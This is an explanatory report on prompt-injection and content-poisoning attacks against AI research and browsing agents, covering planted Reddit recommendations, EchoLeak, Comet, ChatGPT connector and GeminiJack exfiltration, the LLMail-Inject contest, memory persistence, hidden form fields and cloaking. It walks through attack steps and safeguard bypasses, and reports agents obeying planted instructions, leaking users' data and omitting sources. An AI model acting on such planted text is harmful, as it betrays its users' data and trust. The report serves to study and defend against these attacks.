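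Suppose a user asks an agent how to cancel Xfinity, an American home internet service. The agent might search separately for the company's phone number, its cancellation fees and other customers' experiences. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), each search returns only titles, addresses and snippets (short extracts from the pages), so the agent has to fetch a page to read all of it.

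Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov attacked three open-source systems:

- **STORM** researches a question from three perspectives, with three rounds of questions for each.
- **Co-STORM** has several agents discuss the question. Jiang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Into the Unknown Unknowns*, designed it so that the user can watch the discussion and occasionally steer it.
- **OmniThink** builds a tree of subtopics, then selects the passages most similar to each section of the report.

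All three used Google's search results and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. STORM retrieved an average of 28.4 different pages per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 5.9.

### Different questions, same pages

The researchers wrote questions on topics where people value other users' advice and an attacker could profit, such as local restaurants, dating apps and cancelling subscriptions. They had a model reword each question ten times and tested 176 questions on 11 topics. The results therefore cover topics like these, not web searches in general.

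They measured how often each page came up within a topic. A page's recurrence is:

recurrence = questions on the topic for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ all questions on the topic

OmniThink retrieved one video comparing two vacuum cleaners for all 11 of its questions on that topic. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a page of user-generated content that it retrieved for two or more questions. STORM found 48 such pages for questions about Xfinity, but only one for questions about weight-loss supplements.

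Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the agents' material came from eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. For the two commercial products, they could see only the citations.

| System | User-generated share of retrieved pages | User-generated share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% |
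| Gemini Deep Research | Unknown | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Unknown | 0.4% |

OpenAI's product cited user-generated content only three times in 176 reports. It may have read more than it cited, but the low count suggests that not all deep-research products depend on Reddit.

These shares are a rough guide to where an attacker could write. They include YouTube, which supplied 31.9 percent of Gemini's user-generated citations, even though a commenter can't change a video's title or description. Reddit alone accounted for about 7 percent of all Gemini's citations. The count covers only eight platforms and leaves out many other places where strangers can post, including Xfinity's customer forum and Yelp, which some of the sample reports cite.

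A citation also doesn't prove that a page influenced the report. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) studied AI search tools' answers to political questions in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*. They found that the tools often cited sources that are easy to publish on, but the answers reflected the content of those sources poorly.

### Planting a recommendation

The attack has three steps:

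1. The attacker searches for many versions of a question and notes which pages open to public contributions keep appearing.
2. The attacker writes a short recommendation that uses the same terms as the question.
3. The attacker posts it on one of those pages, for instance as a Reddit comment.

The wording matters because models tend to rely on text that resembles the question. Triedman told the news site 404 Media that a snippet of 11 to 15 words that closely matches the question can be particularly convincing (*It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*).

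The researchers considered it unethical to post false recommendations on the live web, so they built a simulator called GeoStorm. It sits between the agent and the search service. The agent runs real searches, and GeoStorm adds the planted text to what the agent receives only when the results include the page the attacker has chosen.

In the main experiment, GeoStorm added about 13 words of planted text to a snippet of about 25 words. All the recommended products and services were invented. One planted sentence claimed that SilverPath was the leading dating app for divorced men over 50. With that sentence added, Co-STORM's report presented SilverPath as the top choice and cited the Reddit thread, whereas the report without it discussed eHarmony, Match and Hinge. In another case, the planted sentence claimed that many customers used a service called CancelEase to leave Xfinity. STORM's report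 said that "some customers" had done this, with no hint that the only source was a single anonymous comment.

The simulated attack was easier than a real one in two ways. Google decides which words appear in a snippet, so a real commenter cannot be sure that their sentence will be included. The researchers also chose the target pages from earlier, unattacked runs of the same questions. A real attacker would have to guess how people phrase their questions and which pages the agent will find. Running an open-source agent would help only partly, because Co-STORM and STORM shared just 37 of the 181 recurring pages that either found.

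### Exposure and mention

A report can name an invented product only if the agent has received the text about it. The researchers confirmed that no report named one otherwise. The chance of success is therefore the product of two others:

chance of a mention = chance of exposure × chance of a mention given exposure

For Co-STORM, this is 60.6% × 50.6%, or about 30.7%. The table gives the results when the attacker targeted one page per topic.

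| System | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Zhang and colleagues call exposure the bottleneck, which fits Co-STORM's notes because the system kept every planted sentence it retrieved. For the mentions in this table, repetition was the greater obstacle, since each system was more likely to receive the planted sentence than to repeat it after receiving it.

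Exposure is still the step an attacker has most reason to worry about. It varies by topic, and the agents hardly ever retrieved a target page for questions about muscle-building or weight-loss supplements. It also depends on the search engine and the site's moderators, whereas the attacker can keep testing different wordings on a private copy of the agent.

An attacker can raise exposure by writing on more pages. With three target pages per topic, the mention rate rose to 40.9 percent in Co-STORM, 45.8 percent in STORM and 32.8 percent in OmniThink. The researchers also simulated planting text across a whole section of a site, such as a subreddit (one of Reddit's topic forums). STORM's mention rate reached 51.4 percent, but OmniThink's fell to 20.0 percent even though its exposure rose to 86.4 percent. On the real site, an attacker would have to comment in every thread the agent might find,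 and moderators would be much more likely to notice.

How often exposed reports included the recommendation varied with its subject. Depending on the system, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45 to 100 percent of these reports, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30 percent. The researchers suggest that the model was more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency.

The length of the planted text also mattered. For questions about Xfinity, texts of about 8 words led to mentions in 15 to 43 percent of exposed reports, and texts of about 21 words led to mentions in 50 to 100 percent. Longer texts, up to 131 words, brought no further gain. These figures cover a single topic and are rough. At 13 words, Co-STORM's rate was 72 percent in this test but 41 percent on the same topic in the main experiment.

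In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani and Wang (2026) separated the same two steps using even subtler text. The attacker added one mention of an invented brand, with no praise, to an informational article. The brand appeared in up to 62.7 percent of answers overall, and in up to 75.9 percent when the passage reached the model. The searches covered only 1,000 articles, so the passage was far more likely to reach the model than it would be on the open web. The attacker also needed to edit the article itself, which an ordinary account allows on a wiki but not on most sites.

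### When the agent reads the whole thread

The main experiment used snippets because Reddit blocks the simple page requests that the three systems make. Commercial agents may have better access, so the researchers also supplied full Reddit threads from an archive. For each topic, they targeted three threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 words of planted text to the end of each.

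| System | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

Zhang and colleagues compare these results with the one-page snippet attack and find only a modest drop in the chance of a mention given exposure. The three-page snippet attack is a closer match, and compared with it, that chance was 9 to 12 percentage points lower in every system. The surrounding discussion diluted the planted text somewhat, but the attack still worked in a large share of cases.

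This test represents what a commenter can do more realistically, because it doesn't assume that Google will choose the planted sentence for a snippet. Its position at the end of the thread also made the attack less likely to succeed, because Co-STORM and STORM truncate long material. A popular reply near the top would have a better chance of reaching the model.

### A compound that does not exist

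After releasing a draft, the researchers learned that moderators of Reddit's supplement forums were already dealing with similar spam. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers were flooding a biohacking forum to influence AI answers, and that its moderators responded by banning discussion of peptides.

The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from posts in such forums. The questions concerned substances with little or no authoritative evidence behind them, many sold without approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. In the planted text, the writer described being disappointed by the substance in question, switching to a fictitious one and feeling better.

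Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 questions (21.5 percent) and named the invented substance in 46 reports, which is 10 percent of all the reports and 46.5 percent of those exposed to the text. One report gave the share of users on a medical website who had found the real drug ineffective, then added that some of them had switched to the invented one. This made the planted comment look like part of the website's data.

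Exposure was lower than in the main experiment because the questions were more varied, so fewer of them led to the same page. Questions about ordinary supplements for building muscle or losing weight rarely led to a target page, probably because established health sites dominate those results. An attacker has a better chance with an obscure substance, which is more worrying because the user also has fewer reliable sources to check.

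### Blocking the sites

The simplest defence is to stop the agent from using sites with user-generated content. The researchers removed the eight platforms from Co-STORM's search results and ran all 176 questions again.

| Measure | All sites allowed | Eight platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Average quality score (out of 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

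Zhang and colleagues write that blocking "degrades output quality", but the quality score, assigned by another language model, fell by less than 1 percent, and the diversity score by only about 3 percent. They argue that the quality score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, and that the diversity score does not fully capture what is distinctive about personal accounts.

Both criticisms are reasonable, but they show only that the test could have missed a loss, not that one occurred. A better test would use questions whose most useful answers come from other customers, such as what Xfinity's staff say when someone tries to cancel, and ask people with that experience to judge the reports. Until someone runs that test, a developer could reasonably block these sites for questions about health or money, where a false recommendation can do serious harm, and allow them for questions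 about restaurants.

A blocklist protects only against the sites on it, so an attacker could move to a smaller forum or a company's own customer board.

### Filtering the planted text

Another defence is to check each piece of text before the agent uses it. A common method measures perplexity, which is how unlikely the words are according to a language model. This catches some older attacks because they relied on strings of near-gibberish.

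The filter would make matters worse here. The researchers compared 300 genuine snippets with 300 that contained planted text, and the planted ones had lower perplexity on average. A filter that removed the most surprising text would therefore discard genuine comments, with their slang and mistakes, and keep the advertisements. Flagging the least surprising text instead wouldn't help much. The best of three such methods would rank a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random genuine one only about two-thirds of the time, and an attacker could defeat it by writing less smoothly.

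The researchers also considered asking a language model to judge each snippet. Checking only user-generated content would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls, and checking everything would add 33 to 61 percent. They report no detection rates for either approach. The main difficulty is that an honest diner and a paid promoter can recommend a restaurant in the same words. Zhang told 404 Media that human moderators face the same problem.

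### Checking the finished report

The last defence the researchers tested looks for signs of manipulation in the report itself. They compared each successfully attacked report with an unattacked report on the same question. The two were more alike than pairs of unattacked reports on the same topic, so a check for unusual reports would probably not catch the attack.

That result is partly due to the choice of comparison, because the pairs of unattacked reports answered different questions and would be less alike anyway. It still shows that overall similarity is a poor test, since the attack changes only a sentence or two of a long report.

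A more direct check would be to search for each recommended product in independent sources. None would have mentioned SilverPath or CancelEase. The instruction in *Voluntary Servitude* that made agents seek support for safety warnings worked similarly. But a real attacker would usually promote an existing product with its own website, so the check would need to do more than confirm that the product exists.

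Telling agents to check their sources more carefully can also make their reports worse. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, told agents to cross-check their sources and distrust claims that only a few of them made. This cut the success rate of one attack from 20.0 to 8.8 percent. But when there was no attack, the share of reports in which the agent chose the best product fell from 100 to 86.2 percent, a much larger drop than Zhang and colleagues measured from blocking.

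### Newer models

GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and Chen and colleagues found that the choice of model affected vulnerability to false web pages more than anything else they varied.

Experiments by Luo and colleagues suggest that newer models are harder to manipulate with simple praise. They asked three models from 2026 to compare invented products, and planted three web pages that called the third-best product the best. The agents read the pages in every run and nearly always cited them, but they never made that product their top choice on well-covered topics, and did so in only 6 percent of runs on topics with few other pages. Zhang and colleagues used a looser standard, counting any mention of the product, even if the report only listed it as one option.

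A less direct attack worked better. One planted page was a buying guide that agreed with the other reviews but introduced an invented measure of quality, which it claimed most reviewers overlooked. Two other pages explained the measure and reported that the attacker's product scored highest on it. The agents made that product their top choice in 16 percent of runs on well-covered topics and 28 percent on the others. The attack used three new websites, so it can't be carried out with a forum account alone, but a forum user could introduce a made-up measure in the same way.

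### What happens on the live web

Zhang and colleagues could not attack the commercial products because they had no way to alter search results on the companies' servers. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks and defences in this field and found none that tested a planted page from start to finish on a commercial deep-research product.

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes an experiment on live AI search tools. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that these tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but the researchers had little success with most of their other topics.

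The largest unknown is how many planted comments would survive moderation. In GeoStorm, the planted text is always in place when the agent finds the page. On Reddit, a comment has to stay up until a search engine indexes it, and often until a user asks a question that leads the agent to it. If moderators deleted half of the comments in time, and the rest worked as well as in the simulation, Co-STORM's mention rate would fall from 30.7 to about 15 percent. The attacker could post again, but this could make the pattern easier for moderators to spot.

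## Emails, invitations and shared documents

An attacker can email a chosen victim directly, which puts the message in a mailbox that the victim's agent may search. A planted Reddit comment works only if moderators leave it up and someone's agent happens to find it, whereas an email has no moderators to remove it and no other users to report it. Checking the sender's address does little good, because an attacker can write from a genuine account. Calendar invitations and shared documents offer attackers much the same advantages.

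An agent that reads someone's mailbox can often read their files and work chats too, so an attacker can steal more. Attackers can also hide text more easily in email than in reviews, because HTML email lets the sender set the size and colour of the letters, while most review forms accept little more than plain text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack called ShadowLeak, which used an email containing instructions that the recipient could not see. The instructions told ChatGPT's Deep Research, which the user had connected to Gmail, to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might never have appeared in the records of the user's browser or employer.

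Attackers who send a message have a harder time retrieving stolen data than those who post a public comment. In Brave's test, a Reddit comment made Comet post the stolen login code as a public reply. A sender cannot read the victim's mailbox, so the agent has to send the data in a message or request a web address on a server whose logs the attacker can read.

### EchoLeak, from received email to leaked data

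Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files, internal sites and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make it leak what it had retrieved. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains the attack:

1. **The email arrives.** Its instructions appear to address the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's detector for injections lets it through.
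2. **Copilot retrieves it.** The email is long and repeats the instructions under headings on common workplace topics, such as leave and the induction of new staff. When the employee asks Copilot about one of these topics, its search is likely to return part of the email.
3. **The model follows it.** The planted text asks for the most sensitive information in the context, which now also holds the employee's own material. It asks the model to put this information into the web address of an image.
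4. **The image stays in the answer.** Copilot normally removes links and images that point outside the organisation, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them.
5. **The browser requests the image.** Copilot's page allows images only from approved domains. One of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, so Teams passed the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker's server.

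The email also included an instruction to its reader not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not name the email as a source. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Only the first three steps depended on how a model or detector reads text. The last two exploited ordinary gaps in Copilot's link filter and its list of approved domains, which Microsoft could close without making the model better at recognising planted instructions.

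Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips the kind of link used in the attack, and embedded images, from incoming external content. It also mentions new options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. These options give stronger protection because the attacker's text never reaches the model, but Copilot then cannot answer questions about what a customer or supplier wrote.

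Aim Security has given two accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, as far as the researchers knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of answers for customers, organisations can set Copilot to ignore external emails. Both would be true if Microsoft added that setting while fixing the flaw.

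### An invitation to a job interview

Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for agents, attacked Perplexity's Comet with a calendar invitation. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a test with two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. The victim only had to ask Comet to accept the meeting.

The invitation began with believable details of a job interview. Below a long run of blank lines, where few people would scroll, was text that imitated a button on the page and a reminder from Comet's own software. This text said the normal accept button was broken and directed the agent to the attacker's website. The instructions there were in Hebrew because the researchers had found that this made Comet's safeguards easier to bypass. They described a search through the user's files as a treasure hunt. Comet opened a password file on the victim's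 computer, then loaded a web address that included the file's contents. It warned the user only after the data had been sent in one run, and not at all in another.

The invitation only brought the agent to a site where the attacker controlled every word and button and did most of the persuading. An agent that refused to follow links from invitations would have been safe from this attack, but less useful for meetings with an agenda on a web page.

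Zenity Labs reported the flaw in October 2025, and Perplexity changed the browser's code to block the agent's access to local files. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the researchers got round the block twice, by writing the file's address in a different form and by adding an ending to it, before Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February 2026 that the attack no longer worked.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants that began with an invitation, an email or a shared document. They write that an attacker needed only to send an invitation or email with a simple prompt in its subject line. The victim then asked Gemini an everyday question about their messages, meetings or files. In tests on the researchers' own accounts and homes, Gemini deleted calendar events, opened windows, switched on a boiler and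 started a video call that showed the user.

In a statement, Google called these techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of all 14. But it treated the report as a high priority, and added more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injections. A confirmation helps most when the action is plainly unrelated to the request. Someone who asked about tomorrow's meetings will probably refuse a request to open the windows, but might agree to open a link that seems to belong to one of the meetings.

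### A document with invisible text

In 2025 Zenity Labs tested ChatGPT's connectors, which let it search services such as Google Drive. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a document with instructions in tiny white text. The victim had to upload the document to ChatGPT and ask for a summary, which was more than the victim who accepted a meeting had to do.

The hidden text claimed that the request for a summary was a mistake and that the user was a developer who urgently needed some API keys, which are passwords for software. ChatGPT searched the victim's Drive for the keys and put them into the address of an image, much as Copilot had done. OpenAI had prepared for this, and ChatGPT would not display an image from the researchers' server. But it did display images stored on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where any customer can log requests. The researchers put an image there and read the keys in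 the log.

The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reported that the attacker only had to share the document, and the victim did not have to do anything. In Zenity Labs' own demonstration, the victim had to upload it. The difference matters because a person who uploads a file has at least decided to trust it.

The security company Noma found an attack, which it called GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for organisations. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains that the attacker only had to share a document with an employee or send them an email or invitation. When the employee later ran a related search, Gemini retrieved the planted text, followed its instructions to search the company's data, and put the results into an image address. Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, and Google had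 resolved it by November.

| Case | What the victim did | How the data left |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (email) | Asked Copilot a question about work | Image request passed on by Microsoft Teams |
| Comet (invitation) | Asked the agent to accept the meeting | Visit to the attacker's web address |
| ChatGPT (document) | Uploaded the document and asked for a summary | Image request to Azure storage |
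| GeminiJack (document, email or invitation) | Ran a routine search | Image request to the attacker's server |

The researchers who found these attacks call all four "zero-click". In each case, the victim had to ask the agent for something but did not click on anything suspicious. In EchoLeak and GeminiJack, the victim did not have to know that the attacker's message existed, so advice to be careful with unfamiliar files would not have helped.

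#### Résumés and papers

If an employer uses a model to read applications, a job applicant can be almost sure that their text will reach it. David C gives the example of a candidate who hid a command in a CV. An author could do the same in a paper submitted to a journal that uses a model as a reviewer. Both attacks would steer the model's assessment, so limiting its tools would make no difference.

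A job applicant who hides a sentence in a document takes a risk that an anonymous sender does not, because the document has their name on it and anyone who selects the text can find the sentence. An employer can give the model a picture of each page instead of the file's text. This removes invisible letters but not very faint ones, which Comet read in Brave's screenshot test.

### LLMail-Inject, a contest in attacking an email assistant

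These cases show that an attack can work but not how many attempts it takes. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which Microsoft and several research institutes measured this. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to trick a simulated email assistant.

Each participant wrote an email. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about a project or budget. The attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, no defence detected it, and the assistant sent a particular message to the attacker's address. At the hardest of the four levels, that message had to include a profit forecast from someone else's email.

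Participants knew which defences they faced and learned after each attempt which stages they had passed, but they could not see the assistant's replies or its system prompt. One successful email read like a note from a stressed colleague who wanted a confirmation sent at once and promised pizza and beer in return.

The table gives the share of teams that eventually succeeded at the hardest level in the first phase, when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini.

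| Defence | How it works | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Judges whether an email looks like an injection | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the emails' text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | Checks whether the model's internal activity drifts from the user's task | 44.0% |
| LLM judge | Asks another language model whether an email contains an injection | 31.8% |
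| All of these together | The email has to get past every one | 16.6% |

Fewer than 1 percent of the first phase's 370,724 submissions succeeded, a much lower rate than the share of teams that succeeded. The share of teams is the better guide to the danger from a determined attacker, who needs to succeed only once against a chosen victim. Successful teams needed an average of 89 attempts to get past the text classifier, 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the LLM judge, with large differences between teams.

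An attacker can test emails on their own accounts instead of sending the victim hundreds of strange ones, which would alarm most recipients. Zenity Labs refined its invitation this way, with no limit on attempts, until it worked reliably.

Participants had trouble writing an email that both evaded the defences and manipulated the model. About 19 percent of the emails that the defences caught had led the model to use its tool for sending messages, compared with only 4 percent of those that escaped detection. A detector can therefore reduce successful attacks by more than its detection rate suggests, because attackers have to use weaker wording to avoid it.

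The text classifiers still missed about a third or more of the attack emails that succeeded against the model. Genuine emails often contain requests, and a classifier given only the text has little to distinguish a colleague's request from an attacker's. The LLM judge detected 99.4 percent of the successful attacks from the first phase and flagged none of the harmless test emails. However, those test emails were synthetic, and real office email may contain more requests that look suspicious.

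In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. After that, no submission defeated all the defences together on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on other models and counted how often each model sent the message. GPT-4o sent it 58 percent of the time, GPT-5 mini 47 percent, a Meta model trained specifically to resist injections 32 percent, and GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning 22.8 percent. The Meta model had scored below 5 percent on older tests with fixed attack templates. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails using techniques from the successful ones. Without revision, 90 of these worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

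### What AI companies reported in 2026

Browser agents face the same emails when a user asks them to handle an inbox. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to find weaknesses in its browser agent. In one test, according to TechInformed, the attacker planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation note. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and followed its instruction. OpenAI's updated defences then flagged the same attack.

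OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger automated attacker, trained against many defending models in scenarios where it might control an email's body, part of a web page or a tool's output. In a separate set of scenarios, the attacker found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for human testers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which scored above 97 percent on several tests of injections in browsing and developer tools.

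Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 are similar. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. A year earlier, Willison (2025) quoted an attack success rate of 23.6 percent over 123 test cases for Anthropic's first Chrome agent running without safeguards.

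None of these rates measures email alone, so an agent may resist attacks in web pages better than attacks in messages. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but if they were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of about 2 percent could still produce that result.

Zenity's researchers found a way to attack Claude in Chrome by email. The victim asked for a summary of their inbox, which contained one malicious message. The agent then leaked the victim's Gmail, shared their entire Google Drive and helped the attacker take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in the mode in which Claude is supposed to ask before acting. Zenity demonstrated the attack but did not publish a success rate, and the model may have been older than Opus 5. The demonstration shows how much an attacker can gain from one success when the agent is logged in to all of its user's accounts.

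### Text that stays in the agent's memory

Deleting a malicious email does not always end the attack. Many agents save notes about their users and load them in later conversations. Suppose an email claims that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent saves this as a fact. Weeks later, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier. The email may have been deleted by then, and the note, which the agent wrote in its own words, may not show that the claim came from a stranger.

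Nassi and colleagues' attacks on Gemini included this kind of lasting memory change. Zenity's researchers altered the browser's history instead of the agent's notes. One click on a link let them add false entries, which agents later treated as facts about the user. As a result, Gemini deleted working servers from the victim's cloud account, and OpenAI's Atlas gave the attacker access to a private GitHub repository. The false entries stay until the user clears the history.

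Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured how often planted text survives from one session to the next. They tested five models on 486 cases in shopping, travel and finance. In the first session, the agent received the attacker's text and could save it in its memory, a file or another lasting store. The researchers then deleted the conversation and began a new session with a harmless request. An attack had to pass three stages:

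overall success = share saved × share of those loaded later × share of those acted on

On average, the agents saved the text in 77.4 percent of attempts. A later session loaded the saved text in 86.3 percent of those cases, and after loading it, the agent did what the attacker wanted 64.6 percent of the time. Overall, 41.9 percent of attacks succeeded.

Models with similar overall attack success rates can have different weaknesses. In the shopping cases, GLM-5.1 saved the attacker's text 37 percent of the time but always acted on it once a later session had loaded it, so the attack succeeded in about 35 percent of cases overall. Llama 3.1 8B saved the text 96 percent of the time but acted on it in 40 percent of the cases where it was loaded, for an overall rate of 28 percent. GLM-5.1's developers would gain most from checking saved notes before the agent acts on them, and Llama's from controlling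 what the agent saves.

Whether the text reached the model in later sessions also depended on where the agent saved it. Text in stores that load automatically at the start of every session always did. When the agent had to search its notes, the text came back only about half the time, mostly because the agent did not search.

The attacker's goal affected the success rate most. Attempts to plant a false fact succeeded 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 35.5 percent for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8 percent for attempts to change its preferences. An agent has little reason to doubt a fact in its own notes, but it has to weigh a planted preference against the user's request.

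The rates for email would probably be lower. In the tests, the agent received the attacker's text as a request, which carries more authority than a message it reads while doing something else. An attacker using email would first have to convince the agent that the email's contents were worth saving.

Xie and colleagues also ran four publicly available detectors on the planted text. The detectors caught 0 to 14.8 percent of it when it first arrived, and 0.4 to 36.2 percent when it reappeared in the later session. A note of a supplier's new account number, like a false review, contains no command for them to detect.

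## What site owners and network interceptors can do that account holders cannot

Reviewers and email senders can attack almost only through text. An attacker who owns the site can also change the rest of the page, and a man-in-the-middle attacker can change what an agent receives from an honest site. The table compares both with weaker attackers. "Advertiser" means a buyer of display advertisements.

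| | Reviewer | Seller | Advertiser | Site owner | Man in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run scripts | No | No | Often, inside a sandboxed frame | Yes | Yes, if able to change the page |
| Hide text | Rarely, for example with spoiler tags | Sometimes, in images or long descriptions | Within the advertisement | Yes | Yes |
| Change forms | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Show agents a different page | No | No | At most a different advertisement | Yes | Yes |
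| Target one visitor | No | Only by private message | Groups of visitors, mostly | Yes | Yes, if the visitor's traffic is within reach |
| Alter other people's content | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, for the victims only |
| Inherit a trusted domain | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the frame usually has its own domain | Only if the site is already trusted | Yes |
| Cost | Almost nothing | Low, plus any fees | The price of the advertisement | A domain, hosting and a way to attract agents | A foothold on the device or in a service that handles the traffic |
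| Traceability | An account, often anonymous | Payment details | Billing details | Registration and hosting records | Varies, and the victim may never notice |

A reviewer can post on a domain that is already trusted, whereas the owner of a new site has to get agents to visit it. In most other rows, the reviewer is the weakest of the five.

### A form field that only the agent notices

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests the Environmental Injection Attack, which depends on control of the page. The attacker is either a dishonest developer who works on the site or someone who has planted code in a software library that honest developers use. The attacker does not know what the user has asked the agent to do.

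One example uses the website of the games shop GameStop. The user asks an agent to buy a $25 digital gift card and supplies the recipient's name and email address. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker's code adds a second input field near the real one for the recipient's name.
2. It sets the new field's opacity to zero, so neither a person nor a screenshot shows it.
3. A label in the page's code, of the kind that screen readers use, claims that this is the right place for the recipient's name.
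4. The agent types the name into the invisible field.
5. A script waits until the agent has stopped typing for one second, then sends the name to the attacker's server.
6. The script deletes the field, and the agent carries on with the order.

An account holder could supply only the claim in step 3, as a sentence in a review with no field attached. Steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 require control of the page's code. Without a hidden field, the agent would have to disclose the name some other way, such as by posting it in public, which GPT-5 almost never did in StakeBench.

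The researchers attacked SeeAct, an agent that chooses each action in two stages. It first looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as entering the recipient's name. It then reads the page's code to decide which element to use. An invisible field can mislead the agent only in the second stage, because it doesn't appear in the screenshot.

The best version of the attack captured the personal detail up to 70 percent of the time across 177 steps taken from tasks on real websites. The attack worked best when the attacker's field was a copy of the real one and placed close to it. The researchers also tried to capture the user's whole request, which might include travel dates and a destination as well as an email address. An invisible field never captured the whole request, because the agent decided what to type before it consulted the code. When the field was faintly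 visible, GPT-4V typed the full request into it 16 percent of the time.

The lower figure is more worrying. WASP objects that an attacker who controls a form can read what is entered in it without hijacking an agent, and that objection holds for the recipient's name. But the user's full request exists only in the agent's context, so no script on the page can read it, and the attacker has to deceive the agent to get it.

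Warning the agent in its system prompt did not stop the attack. A person who inspected the page closely might notice the gap left by an invisible field, although a careful attacker could remove the gap. The tests used GPT-4V and two open models, all now old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. Even with newer models, account holders still lack this power of site owners and network interceptors, because a review form does not let its user add an input field.

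### Pages shown only to agents

A site owner can also give agents a different page from the one people see, a practice called cloaking. Every request for a web page includes a User-Agent string, which names the software making the request. The string from OpenAI's page fetcher, for example, includes the name ChatGPT-User. The site owner needs only one server rule to send a different page in response to requests with that name.

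Removing the name would not always disguise the agent. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists other signs, including browser extension identifiers, artificial mouse movements and forms filled in instantly. A site owner who works out which model is behind the agent can choose an attack that suits that model.

In October 2025 the security company SPLX tested cloaking on Atlas, OpenAI's browser. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (SPLX, 2025) describes five invented job candidates with résumés on separate web pages. For one of them, the server gave AI agents a version with grander job titles and extra claims of leadership. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When the same model read the résumés that people would see, it scored her 26 and ranked her last. The altered résumé changed the ranking even though it contained no commands. This was a single small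 demonstration, but cloaking is harder to detect than invisible text in a document, because a recruiter who opens the page sees only the unaltered résumé.

#### TIME's advertisements for agents

The best-documented case on a well-known site involves advertising. On 5 August, Schmalbach (2026) reported in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* that the magazine was giving AI crawlers a stripped-down copy of its articles with advertisements that no human visitor would see. According to TechFeed, one health article was 303,235 bytes in Chrome and 13,409 bytes for Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot. Google's search crawler received the same version as Chrome.

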